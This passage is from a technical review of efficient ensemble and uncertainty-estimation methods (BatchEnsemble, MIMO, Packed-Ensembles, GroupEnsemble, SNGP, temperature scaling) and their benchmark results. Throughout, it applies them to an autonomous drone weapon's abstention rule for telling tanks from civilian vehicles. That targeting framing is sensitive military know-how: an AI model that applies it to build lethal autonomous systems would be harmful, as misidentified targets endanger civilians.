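Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, give each layer a single weight matrix W that all members use. Member i also has two lists of multipliers: rᵢ, with one number for each input of the layer, and sᵢ, with one for each output. The member's own weights are:

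Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means that matching entries are multiplied together, so the weight between each input and output is scaled by one number from rᵢ and one from sᵢ. The software never has to build the scaled matrix, because it can multiply the layer's inputs by rᵢ, apply W and multiply the results by sᵢ.

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights. Each member adds 512 + 512 = 1,024 multipliers, so four members add 4,096, or 1.6% of the layer's weights. Four separate copies of the layer would have 1,048,576 weights. The overhead is larger in networks with narrower layers, and Wen and colleagues report 10% for a four-member ResNet-32 ensemble.

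BatchEnsemble saves memory but very little arithmetic. To get four predictions, it puts four copies of the image in a batch and applies W to each. Wen and colleagues report that this ran three times as fast as four separate networks, which is possible if the processor has idle capacity. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* (Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues, 2020) reports no such gain on one core of a Google AI chip, where BatchEnsemble took 2.55 ms per image, four separate networks took 2.54 ms and one network took 0.63 ms. BatchEnsemble would therefore help little on a Jetson module that has enough memory for several small detectors but not enough time to run them. It is better suited to a chip with very little memory.

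The multipliers also limit how members can differ. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and all four shared weights are 1. A member can double both weights attached to one input, or both attached to one output. It cannot double one weight and leave the other three unchanged, because if three of the four products of multipliers equal 1, the fourth must too. Separately trained networks don't have this restriction.

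### Do BatchEnsemble members disagree?

Wen and colleagues got encouraging results with a ResNet-32 that had four times the usual number of filters. On CIFAR-10, four BatchEnsemble members together classified 95.9% of images correctly, compared with 95.3% for one network and 96.3% for four separate ones. Their ECE was 2.4%, almost as low as the separate networks' 2.3% and below the single network's 3.3%. On CIFAR-100, however, BatchEnsemble's ECE of 8.9% was much closer to the single network's 9.3% than to the separate networks' 6.8%. BatchEnsemble also trained for 50% longer than the single network, because each member received only part of every batch.

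In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (January 2026), Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues at TU Wien reached a far more negative conclusion. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new photographs of the same ten classes, heavily corrupted versions of those photographs, and the house-number dataset SVHN. Deep ensembles and BatchEnsemble had four members each, and dropout used four passes. The figures are averages over five random seeds.

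| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted | AUROC, house numbers | Disagreement, house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 0.323 | 0.893 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.884 | 0.122 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% | 0.308 | 0.888 | 0.010 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.206 | 0.924 | 0.277 |

BatchEnsemble performed about as well as the single network on every measure in the table. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar photographs, it also accepted 29.7% of the house numbers, compared with 31.8% for the single network and 19.9% for the deep ensemble. The deep ensemble's members disagreed with each other about 28 times as much as BatchEnsemble's did.

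The differences in AUROC are less certain than the differences in disagreement. The deep ensemble's 95% confidence interval (0.913 to 0.935) overlaps slightly with the single network's (0.869 to 0.917) but not with BatchEnsemble's (0.868 to 0.908). AUROC here measures how well the averaged confidence separated the two kinds of image. Zamyatin and colleagues do not report how well disagreement separated them. Very small disagreement scores can still rank images correctly, and BatchEnsemble's did rise on house numbers, from 0.002 to 0.010. The dropout result may understate how well dropout performs, because the paper describes training that network without dropout and turning it on only for testing.

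BatchEnsemble saved memory, with 11.2 million weights against the deep ensemble's 44.7 million. It saved little training time because every member processed every image. Training took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble and 15 for one network.

In a second experiment, Zamyatin and colleagues compared the members more directly. They trained a small network, with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted how often two members chose different classes for new digits, corrupted digits and pictures of clothing. Members of a deep ensemble often disagreed, but BatchEnsemble members almost never did, even on clothing. The BatchEnsemble members' weights had a cosine similarity close to 1, so they were nearly proportional to one another, which left the members hardly any room to behave differently.

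Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the result to training. The multipliers make only small changes to the shared weights, and the training signal common to all members overwhelms those changes.

### Does a larger network help?

Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the conflict with the original results to scale. Wen and colleagues used wider and deeper networks and trained them for 250 to 375 passes through the data, compared with 75 in the newer study. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the original gain came from this extra capacity, but they did not repeat the original experiments.

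Wen and colleagues found that diversity depends on the amount of data. With all of CIFAR-10, their BatchEnsemble members disagreed less than separate networks but more than dropout samples. With half the data or less, they disagreed about as much as separate networks. They suggest that a network with many weights and few training examples stays close to its random starting point, so different starts lead to different members. If so, the MNIST test was very unfavourable to diversity, because it combined roughly 53,000 weights with 60,000 training images. The small detectors on drones are arguably closer to the MNIST network than to Wen and colleagues' large networks.

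The starting multipliers may matter too. Wen and colleagues write that random values of +1 and −1 gave enough diversity. Two members that start this way have practically unrelated weights. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the multipliers from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, so two members' weights start with a cosine similarity of about 0.64. They say this follows the original implementation, so the original paper and its code may differ here.

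Other evidence gives only weak support to the idea that scale is the answer. *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) tested BatchEnsemble with three sizes of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using house numbers as the unfamiliar images. BatchEnsemble had a lower AUROC than a single network in five of the six cases. The exception was the largest network on CIFAR-100, where BatchEnsemble scored 0.782 and the single network 0.642. These results are not fully independent of the newer study, which used default settings from the same software library.

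Zamyatin and colleagues also tested a variant that gives the members more freedom. Ordinary BatchEnsemble rescales whole channels of a convolutional layer, while the variant adjusts each small filter separately. AUROC on house numbers rose to 0.911 and disagreement to 0.043, but accuracy on corrupted photographs fell to 52.1%. The variant also loses most of the memory saving. A 3 × 3 filter has nine weights and each member adds six multipliers, so four members need 9 + 24 = 33 numbers, compared with 36 for four separate filters.

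### Several heads on a shared backbone

A simpler way to share is to run the early layers (the backbone) once and give each member its own later layers (a head). The computation adds up as it does for dropout confined to the end of a network. With three heads that each take a quarter of a forward pass, the total is 0.75 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.5 forward passes. If each head is only the last layer, the extra computation is close to zero.

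Heads that consist of only a last layer barely differ. Havasi and colleagues trained three of them on one backbone, and their predictions were nearly identical on all test images. This is partly because, for a fixed set of features, training a last layer with cross-entropy and weight decay has exactly one best solution, so heads with different random starts all move towards the same weights.

Ensemble members differ more when the shared network branches earlier. TreeNet shares the first two of a network's three main blocks and gives each member its own final block. In Havasi and colleagues' tests, its members differed more than last-layer heads, but their predictions were still significantly correlated. On ImageNet, a two-member TreeNet had an ECE of 0.073 on corrupted images, better than a single network's 0.105 but worse than the 0.051 of four separate networks.

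Gillis and Trappenberg describe several attempts to make last-layer heads differ, such as training each with its own loss function or penalizing heads that behave alike. These changes affect only the heads, so, like last-layer dropout, they cannot restore information that the earlier layers have removed.

### MIMO

Havasi and colleagues wanted the members to use different features while sharing one forward pass. Their design, multi-input multi-output (MIMO), changes only the first and last layers of an ordinary network. The first layer accepts M images stacked together, and the last has M heads.

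During training, the network receives M different images at once, and each head has to label its own. If the first image shows a tank and the second a bus, the tank's features do not help the second head recognise the bus, so that head learns to ignore them. The heads come to depend on separate parts of the network. In use, the software feeds the same image into all M places and averages the M outputs. For the wide 28-layer network that Havasi and colleagues tested, the method added 0.03% to the number of weights and 0.01% to the arithmetic, and prediction time rose from 0.63 to 0.64 ms.

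Havasi and colleagues checked whether the members were separate by changing one input at a time and recording which of the network's internal values changed. Almost every value responded to just one input. On CIFAR-10, the members disagreed as much as independently trained networks did. ECE on corrupted photographs was 0.112, compared with 0.153 for a single network and 0.087 for an ensemble of four separate networks.

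However, the members have to divide the network's capacity. As Havasi and colleagues added members, each one became less accurate, and the ensemble performed best with two to four. On ImageNet, a standard 50-layer network did not have enough capacity for even two independent members, so the researchers gave both inputs the same image 60% of the time during training, which let the members share features. Accuracy rose from 76.1% to 77.5%, but ECE on corrupted images was 0.106, no better than a single network's 0.105.

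This is a serious limitation for a drone. Developers choose small detectors because these detectors use most of their capacity on the task, so little remains for extra members. Havasi and colleagues tested only image classification, and a detector would also need each head to locate objects in its own image.

Laurent and colleagues found little benefit from MIMO for detecting unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was slightly higher than a single network's with ResNet-18 and lower with both larger networks. They label their MIMO setting "ρ = 1". In Havasi and colleagues' notation, ρ is the probability that the training inputs are the same image, and a value of 1 would remove the reason for the members to differ. If Laurent and colleagues meant the same thing by ρ, they did not test the method fairly.

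### Packed-Ensembles

Laurent and colleagues use grouped convolutions to keep the members' weights separate, and they make each member narrower. In an ordinary convolutional layer, every output channel depends on every input channel. A grouped convolution divides the channels into blocks with no connections between them. If the blocks stay separate from the first layer to the last, the network is several smaller networks that run in one forward pass.

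Dividing a layer into M blocks leaves each member with very few channels, so the designer first widens the whole layer by a factor α. Compared with the original layer, the number of weights changes by a factor of:

α² / M

With a width factor of 2 and four groups, the number of weights is multiplied by 2²/4 = 1, so it stays the same. For example, a 512 × 512 layer widens to 1,024 × 1,024, and the software keeps only four blocks of 256 × 256, which have 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 weights. Each member is half as wide as the original network. The designer can also divide each member into groups. Laurent and colleagues used two groups per member in most of their CIFAR tests, which brought the total number of weights below that of one ordinary network.

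The results are averages over five runs for ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. Each ensemble has four members, and lower FPR95 is better.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Weights | Multiplications per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.897 | 33.8% | 11.2 million | 0.56 billion |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.878 | 32.1% | 11.2 million | 2.22 billion |
| MIMO | 0.902 | 28.6% | 11.2 million | 0.56 billion |
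| Packed-Ensembles | 0.913 | 23.2% | 8.2 million | 0.48 billion |
| Deep ensemble | 0.913 | 18.0% | 44.7 million | 2.22 billion |

Packed-Ensembles equalled the deep ensemble's AUROC with less than a fifth of the weights. Masksembles, the fixed-mask version of dropout, scored 0.895.

These tests also help answer whether one network can replace an ensemble of the same total size. Abe and colleagues' comparisons covered only familiar classes. On the unfamiliar images in these tests, Packed-Ensembles had a higher AUROC than the single network in all six pairings of network and dataset, with about the same number of weights or fewer. This is fairly good evidence that splitting a fixed number of weights among separate members helps to detect unfamiliar images, although the published table does not show how much the five runs varied.

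The gain depends on the network having enough capacity to split. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the AUROC was 0.798 for Packed-Ensembles, 0.795 for the single network and 0.824 for the deep ensemble. Laurent and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 is too small to divide for that task. They also note that grouped convolutions ran slower than the amount of arithmetic would suggest. They used server and desktop GPUs, so a developer would have to time the design on the drone's own processor. Laurent and colleagues say their method is not ready for safety-critical systems.

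### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation uses the ensemble only during development. The developer trains a deep ensemble, records its averaged probabilities for each training image, and trains one new network, the student, to reproduce them. The drone carries only the student, so it needs one set of weights and one forward pass. Training takes more computation overall because the developer trains the student as well as the ensemble. Wen and colleagues trace the idea to work by Bucila and colleagues in 2006, which Hinton and colleagues developed further in 2015.

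A student trained on the ensemble's average prediction does not learn how much the members disagree. Its target is 0.5 whether two members both give "tank" a probability of 0.5 or one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, so it cannot learn to tell these cases apart.

A student can keep this information if it has a separate head to copy each member. Hydra, a 2020 method that Havasi and colleagues cite, does this. The heads still share a backbone, and they copy the members only on the images used for distillation. If the members agree on all the training images and disagree only on harvesters, the student's training targets don't include that disagreement. The developer could add photographs of other vehicles, which wouldn't need labels because the ensemble supplies the targets. The student would then learn to copy the ensemble's doubt about those vehicles, but not necessarily about others.

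### GroupEnsemble for object detection

The designs above mostly classify one object per image, while a drone's detector also has to find the objects. *GroupEnsemble* (Yang, Popović and colleagues, March 2026) presents a shared-network ensemble for detection transformers (DETR), a family of object detectors. In these detectors, an encoder turns the image into features, and a decoder turns those features into boxes and classes. The decoder starts from learned vectors called object queries, each of which can produce one detection.

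Group DETR, an existing training method, speeds up learning by training several groups of queries, then discards all but one. GroupEnsemble keeps all five groups. They share the encoder and the decoder's weights, but queries in different groups cannot exchange information, so each group produces its own full set of detections. The extra queries increase the number of weights by 0.7%.

The software then merges detections that overlap strongly and have the same class. The merged confidence is the highest confidence in the cluster multiplied by the share of groups that found the object. If three of the five groups detect a truck and the highest confidence is 0.9, the result is 0.9 × 3/5 = 0.54. The spread of the boxes measures uncertainty about position. Disagreement about class appears only indirectly, because "tank" and "truck" detections of one vehicle form two separate clusters, each with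 a reduced confidence. An abstention rule that checked only the stronger cluster would miss this disagreement.

Yang and colleagues trained the detectors on Cityscapes, a set of urban street scenes, and also tested them on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog. They used the thickest fog, with 150 metres of visibility. The quality score combines accuracy with the quality of the class and position uncertainty. Higher quality scores and lower calibration errors are better.

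| Method | Quality, clear | Quality, fog | Calibration error, clear | Calibration error, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single detector | 9.4 | 9.5 | 11.8 | 17.1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 18.9 | 17.7 | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| GroupEnsemble | 18.8 | 17.2 | 10.4 | 14.4 |
| GroupEnsemble with dropout | 21.4 | 19.1 | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| Five separate decoders | 19.3 | 17.5 | 9.8 | 12.1 |

GroupEnsemble was about as good as dropout, and combining the two gave the best quality score. The single detector scored badly partly because it gives no estimate of position uncertainty. The five separate decoders had the best-calibrated confidence, and their lead over GroupEnsemble grew from 0.6 in clear weather to 2.3 in fog. Calibration matters more than the quality score for a rule that abstains below a fixed confidence.

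Yang and colleagues call their five decoders a deep ensemble, but the decoders share one frozen encoder. The comparison does not show how a true deep ensemble, with five encoders, would have performed. The fog test also contained only known classes, such as cars and pedestrians, so it measured reliability in poor visibility, not the response to an unfamiliar vehicle.

The published latencies cover only the decoder and come from an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. One group of queries took 10.7 ms, five groups took 18.4 ms, and the five separate decoders, run one after another, took 53.4 ms. Even on that card, five groups used more than half of the 33.3 ms available per frame without the encoder, so a Jetson Orin Nano would probably be much too slow for this model. The method also needs object queries, which YOLOv8 doesn't have.

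### Distance-aware networks

Some designs have no ensemble members and instead estimate how far an image is from the training data. SNGP, introduced in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), makes two changes to an ordinary network. It limits how much each layer can stretch its input, which helps keep the features of very different images distinct. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows as those features move away from the training examples. The first change addresses the main weakness of a last-layer Laplace approximation, which is that the network can map a harvester to a tank's features. A longer paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), contrasts this distance with the distance to the boundary between classes,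 which ordinary confidence mainly reflects, and recommends using both. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) is similar but fits a mixture of Gaussians to the features of the training images. It treats low density as epistemic uncertainty and uses softmax entropy for aleatoric uncertainty.

Both methods need only one forward pass plus a small calculation. Gillis and Trappenberg judge that SNGP matches a deep ensemble's calibration and detection of unfamiliar images, which would make it very attractive for a drone. They also cite a 2022 study by Postels and colleagues, which found that the reliability of such single-network scores depends on architecture and training choices. The constraint on the layers applies during training, so a developer can't add either method to a finished detector without retraining it. Distance is also an imperfect sign that an object is of a new kind. A harvester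 in a summer field might have features closer to the training images of tanks than those of a real tank covered in snow would be.

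## Which method best detects that inputs have changed?

Deep ensembles have the best overall record in public tests with changed inputs, but their lead over a single adjusted network is often small, and on some tests they have none. The tests cover two kinds of change. One alters how an object from a training class looks, such as a tank in fog, and the network's confidence should then fall as far as its accuracy does. The other introduces an object that belongs to no training class, such as a combine harvester, which the software should flag because every possible answer is wrong. A method can do well on the first kind and badly on the second.

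### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then degraded the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. They compared an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference, last-layer versions of dropout and variational inference, and a deep ensemble of ten networks. One of the researchers, Lakshminarayanan, had helped invent deep ensembles.

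Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the images became more degraded. Under mild degradation, the methods had similarly low calibration errors. Under severe degradation, the ensembles had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) and the highest accuracy. Adding networks kept improving the ensembles up to a size of 50, but five networks gave most of the benefit.

To check whether the ensembles did better only because they were larger, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. The larger networks were no more accurate or better calibrated at medium and high severity. This seems to conflict with Abe and colleagues' finding that one wide network can match an ensemble. But doubling the filters only roughly quadruples a network's weights, while the ensemble has ten times as many, and Abe and colleagues matched their networks by accuracy,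 so the 2019 check doesn't rule out size as an explanation.

The best method on clean images was not always the best on shifted ones. In a test on handwritten digits, variational inference was the least accurate method on ordinary digits, but its probabilities were the best by a wide margin when the digits were strongly rotated or moved. When the researchers showed the same networks letters instead of digits, most methods gave confident but wrong answers.

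### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the cheapest alternative to an ensemble, and a fair test of any ensemble should include it. The developer takes a finished network and divides every logit by one constant, the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The developer chooses the value of T that gives the highest overall probability to the correct labels of images held back from training. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence and one below 1 raises it, but the top class never changes. With T = 2, a tank image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 gets a "tank" probability of 0.74 instead of 0.94. A harvester image with logits of 2, −1 and −2 also gets 0.74, because the gaps between its logits are the same.

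In the 2019 tests, temperature scaling was much better than no adjustment, but its calibration error rose significantly as the shift became more severe, and ensembles and dropout usually did better. This is probably because the temperature stays fixed while the images change. Suppose a two-class network produces a logit gap of 4, which gives a confidence of 0.98 without scaling, but such answers are right only 88% of the time on clear images. A temperature of 2 corrects the confidence to 0.88. If answers with that gap are right only 60% of the time in heavy fog, the correct temperature would be about 10, but the software still uses 2 and reports 0.88.

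With more than two classes, temperature scaling can also change which images receive the highest uncertainty scores, because a higher temperature gives more weight to the unlikely classes. Suppose one image has logits of 3, 0 and 0, and another has 3, 0.9 and −10. At T = 1 their top probabilities are 0.91 and 0.89, so the second image is more uncertain. At T = 3 they are 0.58 and 0.66, so the first image is more uncertain. With two classes, the order of the images, and so the AUROC, stays the same at any temperature.

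### Ensembles against temperature scaling

The 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues compares the methods directly on unfamiliar images. The table shows how far each method's AUROC was above or below that of a single network with temperature scaling. "Similar" and "different" again describe how closely the unfamiliar images resemble the training classes.

| Method | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, different | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, different |
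|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.005 | +0.017 | +0.027 | +0.009 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | −0.015 | −0.023 | −0.036 | −0.025 |
| BatchEnsemble | −0.037 | −0.042 | +0.001 | −0.014 |
| Last-layer heads | −0.107 | −0.070 | −0.372 | −0.421 |
| SNGP | −0.036 | −0.036 | −0.027 | −0.035 |
| DDU | −0.107 | −0.005 | +0.025 | +0.016 |

The deep ensemble led in three of the four tests, but by less than 0.03 each time, despite having ten members. Its ImageNet members all started from the same published weights, which may have reduced its lead there. Dropout was behind in all four tests, even with 100 forward passes per image. The last-layer heads had an AUROC of about 0.50 on CIFAR-10, so their disagreement detected changed inputs no better than guessing. This fits Havasi and colleagues' finding that such heads make nearly identical predictions.

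Of the two distance-aware networks, SNGP did worse than the deep ensemble in every test, which conflicts with Gillis and Trappenberg's judgement that it matches one. DDU slightly beat the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10's more distant images, and Hofman and colleagues recommend it when efficiency matters because it requires training and running only one network. But on ImageNet's similar images its AUROC was 0.681, well below even an unadjusted network's 0.777. That is a serious drawback for targeting, where the unfamiliar object is likely to be a vehicle that resembles a military one.

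Images from new classes that resemble the training classes are hard for every method to detect. On the ImageNet test classes most easily confused with the training classes, the deep ensemble's AUROC was 0.717. This means that when a familiar image was paired at random with an unfamiliar one, the familiar image got the higher uncertainty score more than a quarter of the time.

Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, tested a larger and more modern classifier, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They ran the entire training process three times with different random seeds, so the three members of their deep ensemble had different starting weights. The calibration errors are for familiar images, and the last column gives the false-alarm rate on different images.

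| Method | ECE | AUROC, similar | AUROC, different | FPR95, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.01 | 0.780 | 0.908 | 37.9% |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.01 | 0.777 | 0.904 | 38.6% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.03 | 0.788 | 0.920 | 33.1% |
| Deep ensemble, temperature scaling | 0.01 | 0.780 | 0.912 | 35.7% |
| Packed-Ensembles | 0.01 | 0.764 | 0.898 | 38.6% |
| MIMO | 0.02 | 0.781 | 0.891 | 42.3% |

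Lafage and colleagues label the calibration errors as percentages, but they are probably fractions, because a network of this kind is very unlikely to be off by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

The deep ensemble detected unfamiliar images better than the single network with temperature scaling. Its AUROC was about 0.01 higher when those images resembled the familiar ones and 0.016 higher when they did not. It also made fewer errors on familiar images when the software abstained on the 20% with the highest uncertainty scores, misclassifying 8.5% of the rest compared with 9.8% for the single network. Packed-Ensembles detected unfamiliar images less well than the single network, although it had done better in all six such comparisons in Laurent and colleagues' original tests.

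### Good calibration with poor detection, and the reverse

In the vision transformer test, adding temperature scaling to the deep ensemble improved its calibration but made it worse at detecting unfamiliar images. This is probably because averaging spreads out the probabilities, so if the members are already well calibrated, their average is slightly underconfident on familiar images. Temperature scaling corrects this by raising confidence, but it also raises confidence on unfamiliar images.

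A second experiment by Lafage and colleagues shows the conflict more clearly. They trained networks to label every pixel in MUAD, a set of computer-generated driving scenes with 15 known classes and 6 absent from training. The ensembles had four members each, and dropout used ten forward passes. "Overlap" is the average match between the predicted and true regions. ECE again covers only familiar images.

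| Method | Overlap | ECE | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71.6% | 0.51% | 0.813 | 57.2% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 68.8% | 1.52% | 0.832 | 49.3% |
| MIMO | 71.0% | 0.44% | 0.801 | 59.3% |
| BatchEnsemble | 64.9% | 2.73% | 0.834 | 48.0% |
| Packed-Ensembles | 71.9% | 1.91% | 0.826 | 53.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.9% | 1.58% | 0.840 | 51.4% |

MIMO was the best calibrated method in the table, so a developer choosing by calibration error (ECE) alone would have picked it, but it was the worst at detecting unknown classes. BatchEnsemble had the lowest false-alarm rate, but also the worst calibration and the lowest classification accuracy. The deep ensemble had the highest AUROC, but its calibration error was about three times the single network's. Lafage and colleagues attribute the higher error to the random changes they made to the training images.

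Both recent benchmarks concentrate on familiar and unknown classes, so the 2019 study is still the main evidence on calibration for degraded images. Zamyatin and colleagues' smaller test also found a deep ensemble best calibrated on corrupted photographs. In the 2019 study, temperature scaling gave the highest entropy of any method on house numbers, which belonged to no known class, but high entropy on unfamiliar images is useful only if entropy is lower on familiar ones. Temperature scaling was also less well calibrated than the ensemble on severely degraded photographs.

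Standard detection tests compare unfamiliar images with clean familiar ones, but a drone in fog may have to distinguish a harvester from a tank when both are hard to see. If fog raises the tank's uncertainty score above the threshold, the software will abstain on real targets. If the developer raises the threshold to prevent this, the software will also abstain on fewer harvesters. A high AUROC on clear images doesn't show how well the score would separate the two in fog.

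### Total entropy or disagreement?

Total entropy and disagreement between members can both serve as an ensemble's uncertainty score, but each has a weakness as a trigger for abstention. If every member assigns equal probability to a distant vehicle being a tank or a truck, the disagreement is 0, so a rule based on disagreement alone would let the weapon continue, while a rule based on total entropy would stop it. But a total-entropy threshold low enough to flag an unfamiliar vehicle, such as a harvester, may also flag many blurred vehicles of known types.

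There is little direct evidence on which score better detects unfamiliar objects. Hofman and colleagues used disagreement for that task and total entropy for ranking likely mistakes, but they did compare the two scores in active learning, where software chooses which examples people should label next. On one tabular dataset, a deep ensemble averaged 85.7% accuracy over the labelling rounds when it chose examples by total entropy and 78.3% when it chose them by disagreement. On CIFAR-10, both scores gave 84.3%. These results slightly favour total entropy, but choosing useful training examples is a different task from recognising an unknown vehicle.

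The formula for disagreement also affects detection. In the same benchmark, the credal wrapper reused the deep ensemble's ten networks without retraining. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probabilities given by any member, then considers every distribution within those limits. Its score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among those distributions. On CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC from 0.901 to 0.918 on similar images and from 0.928 to 0.952 on different ones. The second gain is larger than the deep ensemble's lead over temperature scaling in that test.

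One possible reason is that the credal score responds more strongly when a single member disagrees with the rest. Suppose nine members give "tank" a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gives it 0.01, with the remainder on "truck". Mutual information is 0.29, because the tenth member has only one-tenth of the weight in the average. The credal score is 0.64, the same as if the members had split five to five.

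Checking only whether members choose different classes is much less effective than using their probabilities. Hofman and colleagues tested a score that is zero whenever all members have the same top class. With this score, the deep ensemble's AUROC on CIFAR-100 images fell from 0.901 to 0.799 and BatchEnsemble's fell from 0.875 to 0.730. Onboard software that records only each member's vote would lose the same kind of information.

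### When accurate Bayesian averaging does worse

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) found that a more accurate Bayesian average did worse than ensembles under many kinds of image degradation. One might expect it to do better if ensembles work because they approximate a Bayesian average. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow sampling method that Izmailov and Wilson, a co-author, had earlier used as the reference for judging ensembles.

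The Bayesian average was more than five percentage points more accurate than one normally trained network of the same design on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. On heavily pixelated versions, it was 44% accurate and the single network 69%. One version of the Bayesian network did no better than guessing on handwritten digits with added fog or changed brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

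Izmailov and colleagues trace the problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined. The corner pixels of the handwritten digits are always black, with a value of 0. A weight that multiplies one of these pixels has no effect on any training prediction, so the data provide no information about it. Its distribution after training is still the prior, so each sample in the Bayesian average contains a random value for it.

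Those random values do no harm until the corners light up. Suppose 100 border pixels were always black in training, and the prior gives each of their weights a variance of 0.04. If noise raises every border pixel to a brightness of 0.5, the border adds a random amount to each first-layer unit, with variance 100 × 0.5² × 0.04 = 1. Averaging over many samples doesn't remove the effect, because the random amounts pass through nonlinear layers before the software averages the predictions. In a normally trained network, weight decay has pulled the same weights to zero, so the lit border adds nothing.

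Black pixels are one case of a problem that applies to any linear relationship among the inputs that always holds in training. For example, developers often copy a thermal camera's single channel into the three colour channels that a standard network expects. Red minus green is always zero, so the training data don't determine the weights that respond only to that difference. A later camera that uses false colours would break the relationship.

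Deep ensemble members avoid this problem if developers train them with weight decay. Without it, a weight on a pixel that is always black would keep its random starting value, because training doesn't change a weight whose input is always zero. Izmailov and colleagues propose a different remedy, a prior that allows very little variation in directions that the training data don't determine.

Undetermined weights can also be useful. In the earlier Laplace example, one of them lowered the predicted probability that the harvester was a tank. The same sensitivity is harmful when noise activates a previously inactive feature in an image of a real tank. With two classes, a last-layer Laplace approximation then only lowers the confidence, whereas random weights in the first layer can change the answer. The comparisons above measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the Bayesian network's confidence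 fell when its accuracy did. If it did, a weapon with an abstention rule would abstain on more real targets but might not strike more wrong ones.

### Uncertain and unfamiliar are different things

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object more broadly that a classifier's uncertainty concerns which known label fits an image, while the tester wants to know whether the image is of an unfamiliar kind. A vehicle too small to identify has an uncertain label even if the training set contains thousands like it, while a harvester absent from the training set may have a very certain label if it closely resembles a tank. They argue that this mismatch causes errors that no uncertainty-based method can remove, even one that represents epistemic uncertainty, as ensembles try to do.

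Such errors could cause many false alarms even when the AUROC is high. Suppose a score perfectly separates 80% of unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, but the other 20% have the same distribution of scores as familiar objects. The AUROC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. But a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar objects has to catch three-quarters of the indistinguishable ones, so it also flags three-quarters of the familiar objects.

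An abstention rule arguably does not need to determine why an answer is doubtful. If a familiar vehicle is too blurred to identify, the weapon should abstain, even though a test of unfamiliar-object detection would count that as a false alarm. On this view, the rule should be judged by how many wrong answers it lets through, whatever their cause, and how many correct ones it blocks. An uncertainty score can be useful by that measure even if it also responds to things other than unfamiliarity, such as blur.

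This reply works for blurred tanks but not for harvesters that the network confidently labels "tank", which pass the rule however the tester counts errors. Switching to distance-aware methods doesn't avoid the problem, since Li and colleagues make a similar objection to treating distance from the training features as a sign of unfamiliarity. They also find fundamental limitations in generative models that estimate how probable an image is.

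### Does disagreement disappear in large networks?

Ensemble members may become more alike as networks grow. In Dern and colleagues' analysis of simplified networks, the variance between members falls as they get wider, by about a hundredfold for a hundredfold increase in width. The members' predictions would then differ less on both harvesters and tanks, even though the members had learned nothing new about either. Li and colleagues also report that larger models and more data do not solve the basic problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs.

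Small disagreement can still be informative. BatchEnsemble's members barely disagreed in Zamyatin and colleagues' test. Hofman and colleagues' benchmark used the same type of network, and there BatchEnsemble's disagreement separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.926, close to the deep ensemble's 0.948. A disagreement threshold chosen for a small network would be wrong for a large one, but a developer can reset it.

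Width is probably a minor concern for detectors that fit on a drone. The theoretical result requires each member to be large enough to fit its training data perfectly, and a detector with a few million weights trained on a large image collection may not be. A more likely cause of lost disagreement in onboard ensembles is that the members share starting weights or most of their layers.

Low numerical precision could erase small disagreements between ensemble members. If the software stores probabilities as 8-bit numbers, each step is about 0.004, so outputs of 0.991 and 0.993 become identical. An ensemble whose members differ by less than one step would show zero disagreement on many images, even if the original differences ranked those images well.

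## What has been tested on radar, infrared and aerial imagery?

Most of the comparisons so far used photographs of everyday objects. Researchers have also tried ensembles, dropout and Bayesian networks on radar, hyperspectral and aerial images, but these tests are smaller and many use simulated images. Their results are mixed, partly because target imagery differs from ordinary photographs.

### Why results on photographs may not carry over

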